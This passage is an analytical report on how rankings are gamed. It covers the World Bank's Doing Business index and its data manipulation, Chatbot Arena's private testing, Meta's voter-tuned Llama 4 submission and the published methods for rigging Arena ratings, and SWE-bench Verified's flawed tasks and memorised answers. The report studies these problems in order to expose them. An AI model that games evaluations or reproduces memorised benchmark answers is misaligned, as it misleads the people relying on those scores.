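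Real investors have much more information than four statistics and a rank, and people risk nothing by saying they would recommend an investment. Doshi and colleagues accept that they did not show that the index affected actual investment, but they did show that the belief behind many governments' efforts was reasonable. In a separate experiment, they told members of the Indian public that India ranked 130th and varied what they said about China's rank. People who heard that China ranked high thought India's rank mattered more.

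### India's climb

While campaigning to become prime minister, Narendra Modi promised to improve India's rank, and he made this a central aim after taking office in 2014. He first set a target of 50th place, and later one of 30th. Doshi and colleagues used Indian news reports and official documents to trace what followed, avoiding World Bank sources.

About a month after Modi announced the effort, the industry department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. India's most senior civil servant called meetings to discuss the rank. Among other reforms, the government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one and put licence applications online. The states agreed to a 98-point plan, and the central government worked with the Bank to rank them on how well they carried it out. Before an election in Bihar, Modi's finance minister used the state's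 21st place to attack its chief minister. Indian officials also lobbied the Bank's team for better scores.

India later rose 30 places in one year and entered the top 100 for the first time. Modi gave a major speech to celebrate the rise, while his opponent Rahul Gandhi said that the government listened to outsiders and should ask the Indian people whether doing business had become easier for them. India ranked 63rd in the 2020 edition.

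The researchers say that Modi undertook these reforms for their symbolic rather than economic value. They rely heavily on his speeches, and a leader courting investors has good reason to talk about signals. They also grant that Modi would have been a reformer without the index. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the ranking influenced which reforms India chose, since the government's plans closely matched the Bank's list.

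### Whether firms noticed

The Independent Evaluation Group found that Indian business groups and foreign investors had not felt the benefits of India's rise in the ranking. They complained about land, labour, bureaucracy and limited competition, most of which the index did not measure. In Morocco, which rose from 128th to 53rd in ten years, a World Bank specialist saw no link between the ranking and "the daily life of enterprises". Russia rose from 182nd to 26th for construction permits, but business surveys showed an increase in some complaints about obstacles.

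Shmulyan (2021), in *Manipulation of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index*, compared Russia's gains in the index with the obstacles Russian firms had reported. Between 2012 and 2019, Russia rose 77 places for electricity and 63 for cross-border trade. In a 2012 survey, only 2% of firms had named electricity as their biggest obstacle, and 3% had named trade. Their main worries included workforce skills, corruption and political instability, none of which the index covered. Shmulyan also notes that fewer new businesses started in Russia while its rank improved. This is weaker evidence, because sanctions and cheap oil helped push the country into recession in 2015.

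Even within the topics it covered, the index was often a poor guide to what happened to firms. The Independent Evaluation Group compared the index's official times with those firms reported in surveys. The correlation was 0.42 for imports, 0.35 for exports, 0.23 for construction permits and 0.10 for electricity connections, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. An earlier study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, summarised by Doshi and colleagues, found that firms in some low-ranked countries got permits faster than firms in countries ranked above them.

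Part of the explanation may be that firms found ways around slow procedures. The index tended to overstate how long firms waited for permits and electricity, so a government that cut the official waiting time might gain points for removing a delay that few firms had experienced. In one country that had thoroughly simplified its permits, businesses told the evaluators that they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe.

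These gaps do not prove that governments faked their reforms. The index may have matched firms' experience just as badly before governments competed on it, and the evaluators did not test whether the gaps grew after 2006. The overall score also performed better than its components, correlating at 0.77 with a World Economic Forum survey of how burdensome managers found government requirements. The index could be used to distinguish heavily regulated countries from lightly regulated ones, but it was much less reliable for judging whether a particular reform had helped.

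Some of the reforms were probably worth having. The evaluators searched more than 9,000 studies and found 103 that met their standards, 85% of which linked reforms of this kind to some economic benefit. They found good support for making companies cheaper to start and for simplifying trade, but none for the index's measures of construction permits and electricity, two of the topics in which Russia rose furthest. Officials in Morocco and Indonesia also went on to make reforms that earned no points, using habits or institutions they had built while pursuing a better rank.

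The strongest evidence of distortion concerns what governments focused on. The Bank wrote memos advising countries on how to raise their scores. Evaluators read ten of these memos and found that they rarely drew on any other analysis of what a country needed. Countries could also make real progress without improving on the indicators. Of 38 Bank country strategies that included work linked to the index, 74% achieved or mostly achieved their aims in that area, but only 45% also showed improvement on the indicators.

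Some governments also seem to have rushed reforms. In February 2008, Albania's government asked the Bank to review a draft law protecting investors, and parliament passed it unanimously a month later. Rwanda's parliament could fast-track laws related to the index. The Bank often gave credit for a law as soon as a government issued it, before anyone had put it into practice, which gave governments a reason to legislate quickly and worry about enforcement afterwards. Nobody seems to have checked whether laws passed this way were worse than others.

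The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) said the index drove a "race to the bottom" in which governments dismantled protections for workers and the environment. The scoring gave governments some reason to do so, because it rewarded lower costs for companies and mostly ignored the benefits of regulation. After criticism from trade unions, the Bank removed its labour measures from the ranking.

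### How the Bank changed four countries' data

In June 2020, eight members of the Doing Business team reported improper changes to the figures in two editions. The Bank paused the report that August and reviewed the previous five editions. In December it published corrections, which Taipei Times (2020) and Report.az's *World Bank* describe. India was not among the affected countries, and Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* reports that its rank stayed the same.

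| Edition | Country | As published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78th | 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Most improved country | No longer the most improved |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Score of 76.7 | Score of 78.5, and among the ten most improved |

For the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), the Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done so. The same eight had reported the changes to the data in June 2020. They had not done so earlier because they feared retaliation.

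In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. Its lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They reported their findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

The China changes came while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, an increase that Shmulyan puts at $13 billion. China was the Bank's third-largest shareholder. From May 2017 its officials complained repeatedly to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other senior staff that 78th place did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the new edition ranked China 85th because countries near it in the ranking had improved more. On October 16 the team approved that version for printing.

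The next day Kim's chief of staff and another aide met the report's managers and asked how China's position might improve. They told the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. On October 18 the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took over the matter and ruled this out for political reasons. Those at her meeting then considered counting only the better of China's two cities, but that rule would also have helped other countries.

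According to the investigators, Georgieva then brought in Simeon Djankov, an adviser of hers who had helped to found the index. He and a few managers looked for changes to the data that they could plausibly defend. They settled on three, to the figures for starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. One of these changed the score for a Chinese law on which experts disagreed. No other country had that law, so the change would not affect any other country's score. The three changes added nearly a point to China's score and put it back at 78th. Georgieva thanked a senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

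Two years later, a draft of the 2020 edition named Jordan as the most improved country, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director overseeing the report, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee went to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for its treatment of debts and reducing the recorded time to comply with a new tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its figures too. Djankov also had the team withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, although the team's own check had confirmed most of that country's data.

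The people accused disputed much of this. Kim said his aides might have misread his wish for information about China's rank as an instruction to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered improper changes. In a statement quoted in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings". She stayed in the role after the Fund's board looked into the matter.

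Djankov denied any role in revising China's figures, and said he did not remember an email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. The investigators thought his colleagues' account more credible, partly because building records placed him in Washington during a period he said he had mostly spent in London. Djankov said two senior officials responsible for the Middle East had pushed to displace Jordan, which they denied. He maintained that it was right to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms because he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data.

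Machen and colleagues did not accuse any government of misconduct. The law schools at Villanova and Illinois had submitted false figures about themselves, but in this case the Bank changed the figures in its own ranking. Chinese officials pressed hard for a better result, but lobbying is common and legal. The changes show how much the Bank's managers thought a few places in the ranking mattered to China.

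### Ranking governments and selling them advice

The Bank also earned fees by advising middle-income and rich countries, sometimes on the rules that the index scored. Most of the Bank employees the investigators interviewed raised this as a conflict of interest. A government that pays for such advice expects its rank to improve. If its rank does not improve, the Bank's advice looks poor and the government may stop paying.

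Saudi Arabia is the clearest example. After its disappointing result in the 2019 edition, Bank staff worked to make the index a larger part of the country's extensive advisory contracts. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech there predicting that the Bank's advice would bring significant gains in the ranking. Moving the country to the top of the list of improvers made that prediction come true. The investigators listed fulfilling the prediction among several possible motives for Djankov, but could not prove it was his motive.

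The fees were probably too small to explain much. The Independent Evaluation Group estimated that paid advisory work connected with the index came to about $20 million over eleven years, a tiny fraction of the capital increase. Even a ranker that gives free advice would want to show that its advice works. The Bank had stopped members of the Doing Business team from advising countries on the indicators they scored. But several members told the investigators that conflicts of interest were impossible to avoid, and that advisory colleagues lobbied them on behalf of client countries.

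Honest advice from a ranking's publisher can also make the ranking less accurate. The Bank knew best which changes would earn points, and several governments hired it for that reason. Countries that took its advice could rise above countries that had equally good rules but had not taken it. This help may partly explain why countries with committees gained more per reform, since many of them consulted the Bank.

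The evaluators asked officials and others in the ten client countries they studied about the conflict of interest and found little concern, although people may have been guarded in online interviews. Machen and colleagues recommended shielding the team from advisory staff, having outsiders audit the data regularly and letting outside researchers see the underlying figures. These measures would make tampering harder but would do less to prevent advice tailored to the formula, which would end only by separating ranking from advising.

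### Chile and changes of method

A country's rank can also change because the publisher changes how it calculates scores. The Bank revised all of its indicators between the 2015 and 2017 editions, and many specialists welcomed the new versions. Suppose a country scores 90 for paying taxes, and the Bank then adds a measure of how easily firms can correct a tax return. If the country does badly on this measure and its tax score falls to 80, its overall score drops by a point and it may fall several places, even though none of its rules have changed.

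This kind of change was behind a dispute over Chile. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the indicators had been manipulated to make Chile's business conditions look worse under a socialist president, as Shmulyan recounts. The accusation remains unproven. The Bank later reviewed the 2016 to 2020 editions, which overlapped with that president's term, and Chile was not among the four countries whose data needed correction. But the review looked for improper changes to data, so it could have missed a biased choice of method that left every figure accurate.

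Motive is hard to establish in such cases because a change can be technically sound and still suit somebody's purpose. In 2019 the team planned to consult governments and then introduce a new way of scoring minority shareholder protection in a later edition. Djankov introduced it within weeks, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank's managers later described the change as sound and consistently applied. The reason for the timing is known from emails and witnesses, but no comparable evidence has emerged about Chile.

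A 2018 external audit advised the Bank to change its methods only to fix confirmed problems. That would limit manipulation, but known weaknesses would also last longer. If the Bank announced each change well in advance and published results under both the old and new methods for a while, outsiders could see which countries had moved only because the method changed.

### Closure and B-READY

The Bank ended Doing Business on September 16, 2021, the day it released the investigators' report. Its statement began, "Trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital" (World Bank, 2021). According to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*, the Bank had rejected an independent panel's advice to drop the ranking seven years before the 2020 revelations.

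The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, or B-READY, which first appeared in 2024. The new report combines experts' answers with surveys of firms. It covers regulations, public services for firms, and how efficiently the two work. It also takes account of the interests of workers, consumers and the environment. The Bank publishes separate scores for these areas and for individual topics, without combining them into an overall rank. A government that changes a law without shortening firms' waits should find it harder to gain points than under the old index.

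B-READY's coverage has grown slowly because surveys of firms take time. The first edition included 50 economies, and the interim edition of December 2025 had 101. The World Bank planned a 2026 edition that would bring the total to about 170, and its *Economies covered by B-READY* gives a goal of about 180 by 2027.

It is too early to say how far governments compete on B-READY. With only 50 or 101 economies covered, a promise to reach the world's top 50 meant little, and there is no longer an official overall ranking. But ministers can still compare their scores with a neighbour's, and newspapers can average the scores and print a ranking. Once B-READY covers most countries, repeating Doshi and colleagues' search of officials' statements would be an easy way to find out whether officials are setting such targets again.

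## Chatbot Arena: ranking AI models by public vote

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using the votes of anyone who visits its website, whereas the World Bank ranked countries using experts' answers to a questionnaire. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Developers began to announce their Arena ranks when they launched models. In early 2025, Meta privately tested more than two dozen versions of a model on the site. How much a developer can gain from such testing depends partly on how Arena turns votes into ratings.

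### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question or request, and the site shows answers from two models without naming them. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because people keep asking new questions, memorised answers help a model less than they would on a fixed test, whose questions may have leaked into the model's training data.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

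P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 contests, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, and multiplying them gives 2.25 to 1, so the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

Arena converts the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. A model that leads another by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. That is about 53% for a 20-point lead, 64% for a 100-point lead, and 91% for a 400-point lead.

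Many models have nearly the same rating. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of contests. That is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of three points per place. A model with a three-point lead would win 50.4% of the time, a difference no user would notice. Arena publishes margins of error, but at the time of the study it did not let models share a rank.

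The votes show which answers Arena's visitors like, but those visitors, many of them software developers, are not typical of all users. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy became suspicious when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far ahead of the rest, while Claude 3.5, one of the best he had used, ranked much lower. One person's experience proves little, but a model can win votes without being the most useful for a particular job.

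### Private tests before launch

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in unusually few contests. This gave them an interest in the result, but their co-authors included university researchers and much of their data came from Arena itself.

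Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the ratings privately and withdraw any they did not want to publish. To identify these developers, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and ten to Google, and found none from university labs. They also found 16 Meta variants on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

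These counts are approximate because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them. The three months also included Meta's preparations to launch its Llama 4 models, so the counts may exaggerate how much more Meta usually tested than its rivals.

The researchers suspect that private testing had been common for longer. On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place. An OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a different Google model regained the lead the next day. Developing a new model takes longer than a day, so Google probably had several versions ready. It may have released one sooner because of OpenAI's result, which would be a mild form of racing, but the dates alone cannot establish this. They also don't indicate that either company cut short its safety tests.

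### How much luck is worth

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model. Their ratings will differ slightly by chance because different people judge them on different questions. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-rated copy will on average score about two standard errors above its true level.

For evenly matched models, ignoring ties, the standard error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

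| Identical copies tested | Expected luck of the best copy | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A 13-point boost raises a model's expected share of wins from 50% to only about 52%. But when neighbouring models are three points apart, it could lift the model four places. Selective disclosure (testing several versions and publishing only the best result) can therefore move a model up several places without any change in quality.

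In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the live Chatbot Arena site without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer who could publish either score would choose the higher one.

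Arena's objection to the paper's computer simulation was stronger. Singh and colleagues report the simulated gain as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the gain depended on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Arena simulated identical models and found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so Arena's estimate is a better guide to how much luck alone can raise a score.

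The effect of luck also fades as new votes arrive. If a model starts with 3,000 lucky votes and then receives 3,000 new ones, its rating will keep only about half of the original boost. Arena is right that this bias disappears in the long run, but developers benefit most from a high rank at launch, before many new votes have come in.

### Choosing a version that voters prefer

Developers usually test versions that they have trained differently rather than identical copies, and people really do like some versions better. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version receives 3,000 votes. On average, the highest-scoring version would score about 42 points above the mean. About 38 of those points would reflect a real difference in popularity, and only about four would be luck that a new round of votes would remove.

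Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlapped only slightly, so part of the gap was probably real.

Arena says that benchmarks exist partly to help developers find their best model. This is a good defence if the version that wins votes is also better for its users. If it wins only because its answers sound friendlier, choosing it may be gaming. Votes alone cannot distinguish between these cases, but an independent test of the model's accuracy might.

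Private testing can also be unfair even when every score is accurate. A developer that tests 27 versions may find an unusually popular one and overtake a rival that entered only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. If testing is open to everyone, this advantage goes to developers that can afford to build many versions.

### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* describes. That put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon discovered that Meta had entered a different version from the one it released, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had tuned for conversation. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had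 seen.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could judge for themselves. It also added the released model to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please voters, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

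Meta had labelled the model experimental and had not reported a false score, but many people reasonably assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that Meta made public only one of the 27 private variants, which ranked second. Luck in choosing among equally good variants is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places, so most of the gap probably came from tuning the model for Arena's voters.

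This is strong evidence of gaming, since Meta gained a high rank from qualities its released model lacked. It does not show that the leaderboard made Meta hurry. Meta reorganised its AI work and increased its spending later that year, but it had many commercial reasons to do so.

### Unequal shares of the contests

Developers also learn from Arena what people ask and which answers they prefer. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question Arena sends the model. When another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

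Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of contests and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Meta's Llama. The published paper counts open-weight and fully open-source models separately, but together they account for 38.6%, so the two sides largely agree on the open models' share.

The shares were unequal partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. The highest daily rate was 34% of contests for a Google or OpenAI model and 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller developer. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Private variants also brought in more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

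Old questions are useful because some are asked again. About 7% of the questions the researchers received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain from Arena data, they trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark.

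| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters agreed with the AI judge, the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% would correspond to a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale. Arena replied that this was unsupported because the experiment involved no human votes. Arena had created ArenaHard, and results on it closely match the live leaderboard. But under Goodhart's law, a test that matches a leaderboard well can stop matching it once people train models specifically for the test.

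The researchers see the slight fall on MMLU as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU does not measure how well a model explains something or follows a request, so the model may have become more helpful in ways that MMLU missed. Large developers also have many conversations from their own products, so their models might gain less from Arena's data than a model trained without such conversations, but they may also receive far more Arena data than the researchers used. The experiment shows that training on Arena's questions can help a model on similar questions, but not how much any company has gained.

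Uneven treatment can also make the ratings less accurate. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired models named only 47. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Meanwhile, the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would not benefit, because its rating would still depend on older contests. In a simulation with four models and changing questions, removing one model halfway through altered the final ranking.

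### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy. Arena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024. In those rules, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. But Arena promised only after the paper appeared to state explicitly that developers could test several variants of a model.

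Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many models as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism, though the policy is of little use to a university lab that does not know about it or has only one model to test.

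The researchers had proposed five reforms. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules as they stood in October 2026.

| Proposed reform | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers can still receive scores privately and withdraw variants |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
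| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Choose contests that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list |

Arena also now marks a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena first proposed this only for developers that had tested more than ten models at once. Readers can see from the label that a high score may be due to luck, but the score still appears on the launch-day leaderboard.

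A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must also promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that it will be the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can test it again. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode if someone notices the difference, but a developer can still test 27 versions and release the most popular one.

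Outsiders' access to the data is less certain. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the October 2026 rules, Arena says only that it releases a fraction of its data, although the code that calculates the ratings is public.

### Entering several copies

Hays and colleagues studied another way to benefit from luck. A developer could publicly release several identical or nearly identical models and leave them all on the leaderboard. Each copy gets its own votes, and the developer can advertise whichever ranks highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

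The copies also compete with everyone else's models, which can help or hurt the developer slightly. Hays and colleagues proved that the extra chance of winning outweighs this effect when there are enough models and votes, as long as the copied model has a real chance but no guarantee of coming first on some leaderboard the developer cares about. Their proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so the problem would exist even with ideal voters.

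To estimate the size of the gain, the researchers took Arena's ratings from January 1, 2026, treated them as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. On the specialised leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, a single copy could raise some models by about eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models. Copies helped much less on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. Copies also did little for models at the very top or bottom.

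The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each developer to rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's rating at the lowest rating of any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, X and Y, and ranks X higher. If X scores 1,450 and Y scores 1,470, Y's score drops to 1,450. If X scores 1,470 and Y scores 1,450, nothing changes. In both cases the developer's best score is X's, so entering Y brings no benefit.

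In the simulations, this removed nearly all the gain from copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless developers were very bad at ranking their own models. If a developer ranked its best model last, that model could be marked down unfairly. Some developers would also have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. For example, a company that cared mostly about the leaderboard for open-weight models might rank its open model first so that it wouldn't be marked down if a better proprietary model got an unlucky score.

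Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction only when the margins of error overlap, or applying it separately on each leaderboard. Separate corrections would remove the reason to lie but could put the same two models in different orders on different leaderboards. The remedy would also need extra rules for models added over time, because a developer could wait for one copy's score and then enter another copy above it. Arena's October 2026 rules do not include the remedy.

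The study does not show that any developer has entered copies of a model to move up the ranking. Releasing five identical models would look odd, but companies often release several similar ones for good reasons, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish those releases from ones meant to raise a ranking.

### Manipulated votes, models and questions

A dishonest developer or its supporters could also try to influence the contests directly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They cast votes to help a chosen model, added copies of other models, and added the kind of questions that suited the chosen model.

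All three methods work because Bradley–Terry ratings depend on every contest. When all pairs of models meet equally often, the ratings rank models in the same order as their average win rates. If A's main rival loses to a third model, A can overtake that rival without taking part in the contest. Adding a model that usually loses to A but beats the rival has a similar effect.

Dishonest votes raised models by up to 20 places. Adding models or adding questions raised them by up to 15, and doing both raised one model by as much as 45. Many models moved much less. The easiest models to raise were those just below a group with slightly higher ratings. Choosing which questions to add would be especially hard to detect, because every vote could be honest.

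Raising a model two or three places typically required changing fewer than 2,000 votes, or less than 2% of the dataset. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a similar rise there might require changing up to about 100,000. The coding and search leaderboards are smaller, with about as many votes as the dataset, so they would be easier targets.

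The researchers did not try any of this on the live site, for ethical reasons. Their main results for dishonest voting assume that the voter knows which models are competing. The researchers could often identify the models from their answers, but less reliably for proprietary models than for open ones. Arena already tries to block bots and limits how often people can vote. The study shows that these leaderboards are vulnerable, but provides no evidence that a developer has manipulated one in these ways.

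The researchers suggest requiring voters to log in, looking for people who consistently vote for one model, and giving each group of questions equal weight. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by models with strong records. It reduced the largest gain from adding models from 15 places to eight, but slightly raised the average possible gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

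Arena began as a university project but is now a company that earns money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a service that sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users judge models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this brought annualised revenue to $100 million by June 2026. That figure projects recent sales over a full year, and the income could fall quickly because customers pay according to how much they use the service.

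Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company's valuation had tripled in about eight months to $1.7 billion. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and launched an Alignment Index that measures how models depart from human values.

The World Bank had a similar conflict of interest, but it involved much less money. At its June 2026 rate, Arena would earn more in three months than the Bank earned over eleven years from paid advisory work on Doing Business.

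No public evidence shows that Arena has changed a rating to please a customer. Its ratings come from votes and a published formula, so its staff have less room for judgement than the World Bank's did. But they still decide how often each model appears, when to retire it and whether to adjust the method, all of which can affect the ranking.

As with the World Bank's advice, even an honestly run service could make the ranking a worse guide to quality, because developers that buy the service can learn what Arena's voters like and train their next models to suit them. Those models may be better for everyone, or they may mainly please Arena's voters. Arena also has a commercial reason to encourage developers to care about their ranks. If it published how many variants each developer had tested and which developers were customers, outsiders could check whether either was linked to a higher rank.

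## SWE-bench Verified and other fixed AI tests

Unlike Chatbot Arena, SWE-bench Verified scores models on a fixed set of programming tasks. It was one of the most influential AI benchmarks between August 2024, when OpenAI released it, and February 2026, when OpenAI abandoned it. During those 18 months, developers quoted their models' scores on it at launch. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

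### How the test works

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported and a programmer fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark tests models on these problems. The model receives the original report and the project's code from before the fix. It can edit the code but cannot see the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which checks that the model has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and a model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

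The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks, and many were unfair. One required the model to give a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not read. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI rejected it if any of them found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then chose 500 of the rest, most of which an experienced engineer could finish within an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

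Scores then rose quickly. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists official results of 40.6% a week after the launch, 49.0% in October 2024, 71.0% in June 2025 and 77.4% in November 2025. Progress slowed in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the test, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

### What OpenAI's audit found

To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

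In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail the model had no way of knowing, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description. For example, one description covered a single mathematical bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% figure is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, which were only those that o3 had trouble solving. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly reach.

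A model could still pass some of the flawed tasks if it had memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

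To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 rounds each. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many.

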